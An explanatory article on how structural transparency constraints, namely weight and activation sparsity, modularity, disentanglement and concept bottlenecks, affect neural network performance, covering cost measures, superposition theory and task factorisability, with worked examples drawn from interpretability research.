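# Task Properties and the Performance Cost of Structural Transparency Constraints

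## What are structural transparency constraints, and how is their cost measured?

A structural transparency constraint is a restriction that developers build into a neural network's architecture or training so that people can read its computation more easily. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights, the numbers it uses to compute answers, and people usually can't tell from these numbers how it reaches those answers. Developers may, for instance, force most of the weights to zero or make every prediction pass through a list of named concepts. Such restrictions can make the model perform worse. The performance cost is either the shortfall against the best unconstrained model with the same resources or the extra compute (arithmetic, in training or in use) that the constrained model needs to match it.

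Reported costs vary widely. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting most of a language model's weights to zero requires 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) routes a language model's predictions through human-named concepts and reports a small drop in performance that did not grow with scale. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, performance stays close to the original when each word can draw on only a limited number of earlier words. Some of this variation comes from the constraints themselves and some from how researchers measure cost. It is unclear how much of the rest depends on the task, since a constraint that does no harm on one task may severely reduce performance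 on another.

### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

Most interpretability research starts from a model that has already been trained. A researcher may train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property (say, whether a noun is plural) from the network's internal activity, or fit a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates this activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary training does nothing to make such descriptions match the model's computation. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and probes have reached high accuracy even on randomised embeddings. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds learn different dictionaries for the same model.

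Building the explanation into the model allows a stronger claim, for which Madsen and colleagues set four conditions. The variables in the explanation must take part in producing the output. The explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes one of these variables in a way covered by the model's training. The human descriptions of the variables must fit them. Together, the variables must account for a stated share of the prediction.

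In Madsen and colleagues' design, the concepts sit between the transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and the output layer. A reader can see which concepts favoured a word, but how the transformer arrived at those concepts is as obscure as before, so the model is far from fully legible. Setting weights to zero, by contrast, exposes the network's internal connections. When a constraint reduces performance only slightly, that may be partly because it provides less transparency.

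### Four families of constraint

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists sparsity, feature decorrelation, modularity and concept bottlenecks as restrictions that developers could impose during training. These four are a workable set of constraint families if decorrelation is broadened slightly to disentanglement.

**Sparsity** limits how many of a network's connections or neurons are used. Under weight sparsity, most connections are zero, so each neuron (a single computing unit) has only a few inputs and outputs. In one of Gao and colleagues' models of Python code, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that value forward so that the string closes with the matching mark. Activation sparsity restricts how many neurons are active at once, without removing connections. Korznikov, Dontsov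 and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each of their main model's wide layers to fire at any position in the text; one of the model's neurons responds to loud noises in children's stories. The aim is for each neuron to represent one feature, whereas in ordinary networks many features share neurons, which is called superposition. Weight sparsity gives a firmer guarantee that few parts interact. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes it as a straightforward way to ensure this, but calls the training expense "a terrible cost".

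**Modularity** splits a network into parts with few connections between them, so that a person can study one part at a time. A warehouse robot might have one network that turns camera images into a list of obstacles and another that plans a route from the list alone. If the robot takes a wrong turn, a person can check the list to find out which network made the mistake. Splitting a network does not guarantee that people can understand its parts. Mixture-of-experts models send each input to a few of many sub-networks, but they do this to reduce computation, and Korznikov and colleagues note that the units inside remain hard to interpret.

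**Disentanglement** gives each underlying factor of the data its own unit or direction. In a model of face photographs, one number would represent the angle of the head and another the lighting, so you could change the lighting number without changing the angle.

A **concept bottleneck** model makes its prediction through a layer of human-named concepts. A network that grades knee X-rays would first score bone spurs and joint narrowing, and then compute the grade from those scores only. In symbols, the input $x$ gives concept scores $c = \phi(x)$, and the scores give the answer $y = \psi(c)$. When $\psi$ is linear, the answer is a weighted sum that a doctor can check by hand. Training requires concept labels as well as answers. Many later versions add an unnamed residual channel for information the concepts miss. There can also be leakage, where the concept scores carry information about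 the answer that is unrelated to the concepts they are named after.

### Three ways to state the cost

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of test items that the constrained and unconstrained models get right. The loss gap is a finer measure. For language models, loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The compute multiplier is the factor by which compute must grow for the constrained model to match the unconstrained one.

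These can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose we train two language models, one of them constrained, with compute $C$ each and get the following invented results.

| Measure | Unconstrained | Constrained | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at sorting film reviews | 94% | 92% | 2 points |
| Loss on general text | 2.50 nats | 3.00 nats | 0.50 nats |
| Compute to reach a loss of 3.00 | about $C/21$ | $C$ | about 21 times |

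The last row shows a much larger gap than the two-point difference on film reviews because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. For their unconstrained next-word models, Madsen and colleagues fitted a loss proportional to $C^{-0.060}$, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 4%. A loss that is 20% too high therefore corresponds to a factor of $1.2^{1/0.060}$, or about 21, in compute. Film reviews are easy enough to sort that most of this deficit doesn't affect the score.

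The conversion is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the curve. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits compute-optimal losses with a floor of 1.52 nats, which no amount of compute can get below, and an excess above the floor that shrinks as $C^{-1/6}$. On that curve the invented models have excesses of 0.98 and 1.48, so the factor is $(1.48/0.98)^6$, about 12. Both calculations also use the unconstrained model's curve, so they show how little compute an ordinary model would have needed to do as badly as the constrained one. That equals the compute multiplier only if the constrained model improves at the same rate. If the constrained model's curve levels off early, for example because the named concepts omit something the answer depends on, no finite multiplier exists. It is safer to train larger constrained models until one matches the unconstrained model.

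### Where the cost comes from

A constrained model can perform worse because it can express less at a given size. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, a model with 8,192 neurons per layer and 8 active at a time reached the same loss as an ordinary one with 1,024, an eightfold difference in width. Their fit across 35 small models has loss proportional to $M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$, where $M$ is relative width and $K$ is the number of active neurons. By this fit, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. Width is only part of a model's compute, so neither figure is a compute multiplier. Gao and colleagues eased the capacity limit by giving their sparse models a full, readable table of how often each word fragment follows every other. The models no longer had to store these frequencies in their few weights, and the loss improved.

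A structural constraint can lower or raise predictive performance, because every constraint is an assumption about the data that may be wrong or right. Suppose house prices in a town are the sum of separate effects of floor area, age and distance from the station, plus a good deal of noise. With 300 sales to learn from, a model that can only add separate effects will probably predict better than a flexible one, which can fit the noise. Now suppose instead that floor area matters far more near the station. The additive model can't represent this interaction, so with a million sales the flexible model will predict much better.

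Optimisation is a separate problem, because training may fail to find a good constrained model even if one exists. Gao and colleagues had to start from a full network and remove weights gradually over the first half of training, or the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models, and still had many dead neurons, which never activate. In Korznikov and colleagues' widest and sparsest model, 22.9% of the neurons were dead. The clearest evidence comes from a small side experiment by Gao and colleagues that compared two ways of imposing weight sparsity. At every level of sparsity, keeping only the largest weights after each step gave a slightly lower loss than learning which weights to drop. Since the sparsity was the same, the difference can only come from training.

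Models with scattered zero weights also run inefficiently on graphics chips, which get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. The zeros break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues cite figures for Nvidia's H100 chip of about 989 trillion operations a second on these circuits and about 60 trillion on the rest of the chip, a ratio of about 16. A regular pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights, suits the chip better but at most doubles the speed in theory. Gao and colleagues argue that no chip could close the gap completely, because routing individual weights takes up space that a block design can use for arithmetic. Their training procedure also computed gradients for all the weights, including the ones it then set to zero.

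The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times therefore has several sources. Better training methods and faster code could lower it without changing what the model has to learn. The task most directly affects capacity and statistics, so a comparison that doesn't control for the other two sources provides little information about the task.

### What a fair comparison needs

The unconstrained baseline must be strong and as well tuned as the constrained model. Korznikov and colleagues come close to an ideal design. They trained ordinary networks at every width, so they could compare the sparse model with ordinary networks of equal loss and of equal width. But all 35 models shared one learning-rate schedule and one random seed. Either type of network might have done better with its own settings, so the eightfold figure is approximate.

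The models being compared must also use equal resources, so it matters what counts as a resource. Madsen and colleagues kept the network design, data and optimiser fixed and added or removed only the concept layer, over a range of compute budgets. This isolates the constraint much better than their comparison of the finished model, Steerling-8B, with other developers' models. Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of peers that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, but those peers also differed in data and training recipe. Even the controlled experiment doesn't count all the compute involved. The concept models learned from text that an automatic annotator had labelled with concepts, and the compute formula includes the extra layers but not the labelling.

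A comparison also has to check that the constrained model is more readable, because a constraint that fails to make it so may have little effect on performance. Barez and colleagues describe an early case, the softmax linear unit, which makes neurons compete so that a few strong ones dominate. Many neurons did become easier to interpret, but the weak ones still carried mixtures of features in their small activations, which a later normalisation step amplified. Someone who looked only at the performance figures would have missed this and concluded that the constraint achieved transparency with little loss of performance.

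As an explicit check, Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most. The language model then used only that description to sort 20 new passages, half of which activated the neuron, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary model of equal loss and 66.7% for the ordinary model of equal width.

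Gao and colleagues instead measured the size of circuits. A circuit is the smallest set of parts that still performs a given task after researchers prune, or switch off, everything else. Their sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar loss. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the smaller circuits, then tried the same pruning on a nonsense task in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". A small circuit can therefore be partly a product of the search. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models more interpretable.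 *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some independent support that it does, finding that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Barez and colleagues propose a more demanding test, which measures how much better people who have seen the explanation predict the model's behaviour on new inputs than people who have not.

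## What is lost when each neuron must stand for one feature?

If every neuron stood for one feature, a person could label the neurons and read a network's activity like a list. But the network would need at least as many neurons as features. Ordinary networks can represent more features than they have neurons through superposition, so a network under this constraint loses whatever benefit superposition provided. In theory and in small experiments, that benefit is largest when a task needs many features, each feature is rarely active, and the network has few neurons.

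### How a few dimensions can hold many features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the trade-off in a network small enough to analyse. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which is a feature. A feature is active with probability $p$, in which case it takes a random value between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and then tries to rebuild the original:

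$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $b$ is a list of constants called biases. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, in which errors on more important features count more. Each column $W_i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$.

In two dimensions only two directions can be at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with the others. Overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature also shows up faintly in the outputs for its neighbours. For a version of the network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues give the loss as roughly

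$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum is the loss from features the network fails to store, and the second is the loss from interference. In this linear network, extra features never repay the interference they cause. The best solution stores the $m$ most important features separately and drops the rest.

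The ReLU changes this because it removes negative interference. If two features point in opposite directions, activating one pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU resets that output to zero, which is the correct value. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too. Most of the remaining error comes from overlapping features that are active together, which is rare when $p$ is small.

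Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of differing importance but gave it only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

### Two features and one dimension

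The size of the gain is easy to work out for two equally important features and a single dimension. Suppose the dimension must stand for one feature. The network then reproduces that feature exactly and can only guess the mean of the other, which is $p/2$. Its expected squared error is the variance of the missing feature. Since the square of a uniform number between 0 and 1 averages $1/3$, this is

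$$\frac{p}{3} - \left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

Now let the features share the dimension with opposite signs, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$ and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exact. If the features are 0.7 and 0.4, then $h$ is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The squared error, summed over both outputs, is therefore twice the square of the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages $1/6$, so the squared error averages $1/3$ when both features are active. Both are active with probability $p^2$, so the expected squared error from sharing is $p^2/3$.

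Sharing gives a lower loss when $p^2/3 < p/3 - p^2/4$, or $p < 4/7$. The dedicated solution's loss is $1/p - 3/4$ times that of the shared one.

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss with a dedicated dimension | Loss with a shared dimension | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 9.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.00331 | 0.000033 | 99.25 |

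*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes a third way to use the dimension, noticed by Tom McGrath, in which both features point the same way and the network stores their sum. Here each output is the average of the two features, and the total loss is again $p/3 - p^2/4$, so the threshold doesn't move. For features that are simply on or off, it does move. Shi and colleagues calculate that sharing then has the lower loss below $p = 1/2$ if the dedicated network outputs zero for the missing feature. If it outputs the mean instead, the threshold falls to $1/3$.

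The ratios in the table make the constraint look worse than it is for a single feature, because dropping a feature that is active 1% of the time adds only about 0.0033 to the error. But with 1,000 such features and 500 dimensions, a network with one feature per dimension has to drop 500 of them, for a total error of about 1.65, while a network that stores the features as 500 opposed pairs has an error of about 0.017. With 1,000 dimensions, neither network needs to have any error. The performance lost to the constraint therefore depends on how many rare features the task needs relative to the network's width, and on how much those features matter.

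The loss also depends on how many features are active at once. Three directions 120 degrees apart can store three features in a plane, but when all three are equally active they cancel out, and the network can't distinguish this from no activity. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove how many on/off features can be active at once and still be identified when their directions are well chosen. With $d$ neurons and $n$ features, the ReLU output identifies the active features with high probability when up to about $d/\log n$ of them are active at random. It is guaranteed to identify every possible combination only up to about $\sqrt{d}$ active features. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, these limits are around 700 and 100, leaving out constant factors. A network gains little from superposition on a task where most features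 are active on most inputs, so it would lose little by giving superposition up.

### Which features get a dimension to themselves

Real features differ in importance, so a network with too few dimensions has to divide them unequally. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a budgeting problem. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

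$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature's capacity is 1 if it overlaps with no other feature, and 1/2 if it belongs to an opposed pair of equal length. The capacities sum to at most the number of dimensions. In the best allocation, adding capacity would reduce the loss at the same rate, $\lambda$, for every feature whose capacity is between 0 and 1. A feature gets a full dimension if adding capacity would still reduce the loss at a rate above $\lambda$ once it has one, and gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss at a rate below $\lambda$.

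Whether features share dimensions depends on whether capacity has diminishing returns. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$. The result depends on the kurtosis $k$, the average fourth power of a feature scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and rarely active features have a much higher one. At 3 or below, the best allocation gives each feature a whole dimension or none, so limiting each dimension to one feature does not reduce performance. Above 3, features whose importance $v_i$ lies between $2\lambda/(k-1)$ and $\lambda$ share dimensions.

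A feature that is zero except with probability $p$, when it is plus or minus some fixed value, has kurtosis $k = 1/p$. At $p = 0.01$, the upper end of the sharing band is about 50 times the lower end, so the constraint affects features over a wide range of importance. With twice as many equally important features as dimensions, Scherlis and colleagues' loss formula implies that separate storage loses $(k+1)/4$ times as much as sharing. That is about 25 times at $p = 0.01$ and 2.75 times at $p = 0.1$, compared with 99 and 9 in the ReLU example. Separate storage loses more in both models, but how much more depends heavily on what the network has to do with its features.

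### From storing features to computing them

A layer also has to combine old features into new ones, such as "the text is in French and mentions a price". A single neuron can combine two on/off features this way, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. But a network that used one neuron for every pair of a thousand features would need 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) show in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* how to detect whether any two features are both on with far fewer neurons. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of $-1$, so that it fires when at least two of its inputs are on. To check whether features 3 and 8 are both on, they average all the neurons connected to both. Other active features also activate some of these neurons, but the average stays close to the right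 answer if only a few features are on at a time. For $m$ features, the number of neurons grows only as a power of $\log m$, or roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

These rates describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues give the power as $\log^8 m$, which they calculate to be about 25 billion at a million features, or a twentieth of the 500 billion pairs. The formula also divides by the square of the permitted error, so an error of 0.1 multiplies the count by 100. Unless the constants that the formula leaves out are small, the theorem does not guarantee a reduction at that size.

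In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) ask what a network needs to be able to compute any chosen list of $m'$ such pairs. They prove a lower limit by counting. A network with $B$ bits of parameters has at most $2^B$ different settings, and each possible list needs its own, so $B$ must be at least of order $m'\log m'$. A layer with $q$ neurons in and $q$ out has $q^2$ weights, so this many bits can fit into about $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons, and they construct a network that comes close to this size.

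| To compute $m'$ chosen pairs | Lower limit | Adler and Shavit's shared network | One neuron per pair, sparsely connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ | $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ | $m'$ |
| Parameters | $m'\log m'$ bits | $m'\log^2 m'$ | about $2m'$ input weights, plus their positions |

The last column follows from the single-neuron formula above, which needs only two input weights per pair. Recording where each weight belongs takes about $\log m'$ bits, so the whole circuit takes on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits. This matches the lower limit that Adler and Shavit prove, which holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. For a million pairs, again leaving out constants, the shared network has about 20,000 neurons and about 400 million weights, while the separate circuit has a million neurons and 2 million weights.

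The resources needed to give each feature its own neuron therefore depend on how the network handles zeros. An ordinary dense layer connecting a million inputs to a million neurons has a trillion weights. Nearly all of them would be zero in the separate circuit, so a chip that stores and multiplies every weight would waste most of its work. A wide, sparse network that skips the zeros could in principle give each feature its own neuron with about the same number of nonzero parameters. Current methods fall far short of this, as the compute needs of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers show.

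Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models would contain less superposition. If a network does arithmetic only for its active neurons, it could replace a neuron that represents several features with several neurons that each represent one, without doing more arithmetic. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction.

The bounds have a limited scope. Adler and Shavit's main construction allows only two inputs to be on at once, and its size grows exponentially with the number allowed. Their lower bound applies to a network that must be able to handle any list of pairs, whereas a particular task may have regularities that let a much smaller network compute it. Hänni and colleagues' network needs fewer neurons because it always computes every pair.

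### Adding neurons without adding parameters

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, directly tested the case for wide, sparse networks. They trained a small dense network, split each neuron into two or four, and divided the original neuron's inputs among the new ones. They then removed the smallest weights until the network had as many nonzero parameters as before, and trained both versions further for the same length of time.

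Their main task was a logical formula with known features. The input was a list of on/off variables, and the answer was "yes" if all four variables in any one group were on. With eight groups and eight neurons, the dense network was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when each group's variables were kept together, and to 88.7% when the variables were divided at random. Random splits help because two groups interfere only if all eight of their variables are assigned to the same neuron. Kong and colleagues estimate that doubling the neurons cuts the expected number of interfering pairs by a factor of about 128.

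The gains varied with the task as the theory predicts. They were largest when the network had few neurons for its eight groups. With eight neurons, they grew as Kong and colleagues added groups, then levelled off at about 16. Wider networks also did better on image classification, where nobody knows the true features, and more so when there were more classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, splitting doubled the dense network's accuracy in some settings. Splitting a layer of 32 neurons into 128 matched a dense network with 1.2 times the nonzero weights. Grouping the inputs by estimated features did no better there than random splitting, which suggests the estimates missed the real features.

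By this measure, moving towards one feature per neuron improves performance. But the measure leaves out the extra neurons and the time a chip loses on irregular connections. The networks were also small, none were transformers, and nothing forced their neurons to become fully monosemantic.

### When ordinary training doesn't use superposition

A constraint doesn't reduce performance if the network would have reached the same solution without it. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute in which this depended on the loss function. The task had 100 features and the network had 50 neurons. Each output had to reproduce one feature if it was positive and give zero otherwise, which takes one neuron per feature. In 2025 Braun's team reported a lower loss than a network could get by handling 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, and took this as evidence of computation in superposition. In 2026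 Bhagat's team showed that the set-up had also mixed the features slightly in the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the clean version. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest, so limiting each neuron to one feature would not have increased its loss. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily, the network spread each feature across 5 to 7 neurons and used each neuron for 10 to 12 features. Handling only half the features would then have given 28 times the loss of this shared solution. The task and the number of neurons were the same in both cases, so the constraint's effect depended on how heavily the loss penalised large errors. These are single-layer toy networks, and squared error does favour sharing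 when the network only has to store features, so the results don't establish a general rule about loss functions.

Neurons can also respond to several features when there are enough neurons to separate them. Two features stored at right angles in two dimensions don't interfere, but if both directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features. Rotating the directions to align with the neurons would separate the features without losing information. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte's team on "incidental polysemanticity" in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes assign several features to one neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can keep them there. Better training could in principle remove this kind of mixing without loss of performance. It is unknown how much of the mixing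 in large models is of this kind.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits the neurons of an already trained model into subunits. It takes the images that most strongly activate a neuron, works out which neurons in the previous layer were responsible for each activation, and groups the images by these contributions. Each group gets a subunit with its own share of the original weights, so a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans becomes three subunits. The shares add up exactly to the original weights, so the model's output cannot change, and the only drawback is that the model has more units. In several image models, the subunits are purer than the original neurons. However, the method adds them together again before the next layer, so the rest of the network still uses the mixture. The method is useful as an explanation and avoids the approximation errors of sparse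 autoencoders, but it doesn't show that a network could do its later computation with the features kept apart.

### Evidence from language models

Limiting each neuron to one feature seems likely to hurt performance considerably on language, which involves a vast number of names, facts and phrases that each come up rarely. Some indirect evidence suggests that width limits performance. Shi and colleagues report an argument by Liu's team that, when a network packs in many more features than it has dimensions, interference should make the loss inversely proportional to width. Across openly available language models, Liu's team found that loss fell as width to the power $-0.91$, close to the predicted $-1$. They treated each word fragment as a feature and looked for superposition only in the final layer, which turns the model's activity into predictions, so the match provides little evidence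 about the intermediate layers.

The softmax linear unit (SoLU), which makes neurons compete, gave an early measurement of the lost performance. The forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* quotes the developers as saying that models with SoLU and no other change performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, with a greater loss in larger models. If the relation is proportional, a SoLU model would have to be about 1.4 to 2 times as large to match an ordinary one. Adding the normalisation step removed the loss, but the developers came to think it did so partly by letting superposition back in.

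The SoLU result supports only the claim that discouraging superposition without adding neurons reduces performance, as the theory predicts. Kong and colleagues added neurons and saw a gain. The two results are compatible, but they don't show how many neurons a large language model would need. The essay *Interpretability Isn't Free* goes further than the SoLU result supports, taking it as a sign that interpretability unavoidably reduces performance. It also quotes the writer Gwern questioning why a modified architecture should have to match the original's performance at all.

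The loss may be smaller than researchers once thought. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neurons with a single meaning seemed rare in large language models, and this belief is a large part of why the field turned to sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons in a transformer's wide layers are as sparse a basis for its features as sparse autoencoders are. If a computation already runs through relatively few neurons, keeping its features apart may take less extra width than a simple count of features suggests. However, a neuron that takes part in only a few computations at a time can still mean something different in each.

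## Does the cost fall when a task splits into independent parts?

Factorisability is how far a task splits into smaller parts that interact little and each need only some of the inputs. A modular network lacks most of the possible connections between its parts, so it should lose little performance on a task that doesn't need them. For example, a network could total a restaurant bill by pricing each dish separately and adding up the results, whereas the value of a chess move can depend on almost every piece on the board.

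Three formal measures describe how well a task splits into independent parts: the most inputs that any single step of the computation needs, how fast the need for training data grows with the dimension of the task, and the entanglement between groups of inputs. Theory predicts, on all three measures, that a modular network loses little performance on a task that splits well and may even do better than an ordinary network. Experimental results mostly match this prediction when developers know the right split and build it in. Networks that have to find the split themselves do less well, and can lose a lot of performance even on very simple tasks.

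### The largest step in the computation

To multiply three numbers, you can multiply the first two and then multiply the result by the third. The task has three inputs, but each step needs only two. A task's maximum arity is the largest number of inputs that any single step needs. (Work on tabular data uses a related measure, interaction order, which is the number of inputs whose effects a model can't separate.) Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022) argue in *Precision Machine Learning* that maximum arity can determine how quickly a network improves as it grows.

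Their argument starts from networks of ReLU neurons, which approximate a curved function with flat pieces. Suppose the function has $d$ inputs, and we cut the space of possible inputs into cubes with sides of length $\epsilon$. There are about $\epsilon^{-d}$ cubes and each needs its own flat piece, so the number of parameters $N$ grows as $\epsilon^{-d}$. A flat piece misses the curvature inside its cube, which leaves an error proportional to $\epsilon^2$. Together these give

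$$\text{error} \propto N^{-2/d}$$

If the network instead computes the function step by step, no flat piece has to cover more than $d^*$ inputs, where $d^*$ is the maximum arity. The error can then fall as $N^{-2/d^*}$, so halving it multiplies $N$ by $2^{d^*/2}$ rather than $2^{d/2}$. For a function of eight inputs, halving the error takes 16 times as many parameters if there is no structure to exploit, but only twice as many if the maximum arity is two. Making the error ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many parameters without structure and 10 times as many with it.

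An ordinary network may reach the faster rate without being given the task's structure. Michaud and colleagues trained dense networks on noise-free data from formulas in the Feynman Lectures on Physics. The error usually fell at about the rate that the maximum arity predicts, at least while the networks were fairly small, which suggests that they had learned the structure. The researchers then hard-coded it by training a separate small network for each operation and connecting these as the formula prescribes. At equal depth and parameter count, the modular networks improved at a similar rate and were slightly more accurate. A dense network wastes some of its parameters on connections that should be zero. Modularity therefore slightly improved performance on these formulas, though the researchers knew the correct structure in advance.

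Maximum arity is harder to define for tasks without a formula. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. By that standard, no task has an arity above two. But the one-variable functions can be extremely jagged, and the error formula applies only to smooth steps. A low arity therefore helps only if the steps are also smooth, and nobody knows how to check this for a task like recognising a face.

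Some designs limit how many inputs each part takes, because a part with few inputs is easier to read. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, describe a transformer whose arithmetic modules typically take two numbers each. After training, a search program looks for a short formula that matches each module, and the small number of inputs keeps the search manageable. A function of more inputs has to be split into a sequence of two-input steps. They report that their method extracts algorithms about as well as an earlier one for recurrent networks. Since both methods aim at readable programs, this comparison doesn't measure how much the two-input limit reduces performance relative to an unconstrained transformer.

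### The amount of training data

A dense network also needs data to learn which of its connections don't matter. In the theory that Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues present in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), the number of training examples an ordinary network needs to reach a given error grows exponentially with the task's dimension $m$, the number of independent ways its input can vary. For example, if each extra dimension doubled the number of examples needed, ten more would multiply it by about a thousand.

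They then consider tasks that are sums of $k$ separate functions:

$$y(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j(U_j^\top x)$$

Here $U_j$ picks out the few directions in the input that function $j$ depends on. A modular network of the same form, which adds up its modules' outputs as mixture-of-experts models do, needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on $m$, because each module handles only a few of the input's dimensions.

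This seems to conflict with the results on physics formulas, where dense networks exploited the structure by themselves. One likely reason is that Boopathy and colleagues treat a network as a linear function of its parameters. This makes the mathematics tractable but leaves out most of what a real network does when it learns new features, so the theory may exaggerate the disadvantage of ordinary networks. However, the ordinary networks they trained on sums of sine waves followed the predicted trends, though with larger errors than predicted when data were scarce. The structure in physics formulas is probably easier to find, because each operation acts on a few variables or on earlier results, whereas the sine waves ran along random directions that mixed all the inputs.

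The two studies agree that a modular network with the right split should do at least as well as a dense one, but training does not always find that split. Boopathy and colleagues cite experiments in which modular networks failed to use their modules efficiently on modular tasks, and they developed a learning rule to align the modules with the parts of the task. They report that this rule improved generalisation on high-dimensional sine waves and on a task that combines several small photographs. A modular network may therefore need extra help in training to get the benefit that theory predicts.

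### Entanglement between groups of inputs

Neither maximum arity nor sample growth is easy to measure from a dataset. Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, offer a condition that researchers can estimate before training. It applies to networks that combine neighbouring inputs first, then neighbouring groups, and so on. In the version they analyse, a network of width $R$ must pass everything that a block of neighbouring inputs contributes to the answer through $R$ numbers, and the condition concerns whether that many are enough.

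For on/off inputs and a label of $+1$ or $-1$, we can list every possible combination of inputs and write down its probability times its label. To compare a block of inputs with the rest, we arrange these values in a matrix, with a row for each setting of the block and a column for each setting of the other inputs. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$ give the strengths of the separate patterns that make it up. Entanglement, a measure from quantum physics, is the entropy of these strengths:

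$$QE = -\sum_i \rho_i \ln \rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

If it takes $r$ equally strong patterns to account for the whole matrix, the entanglement is $\ln r$, which is 0 for a single pattern.

Suppose there are four on/off inputs, all combinations are equally likely, and the label is $+1$ when the first two inputs match the last two in order. The matrix for the first pair against the last pair has four equal singular values, so the entanglement is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, the highest possible. Placing each input next to the one it has to match lowers the entanglement between the two pairs to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, because each pair then affects the label only through whether its two inputs match. A network of width $R$ can fit the labels exactly only if the entanglement is at most $\ln R$, so it needs a width of at least four for the original order and at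 least two for the new one.

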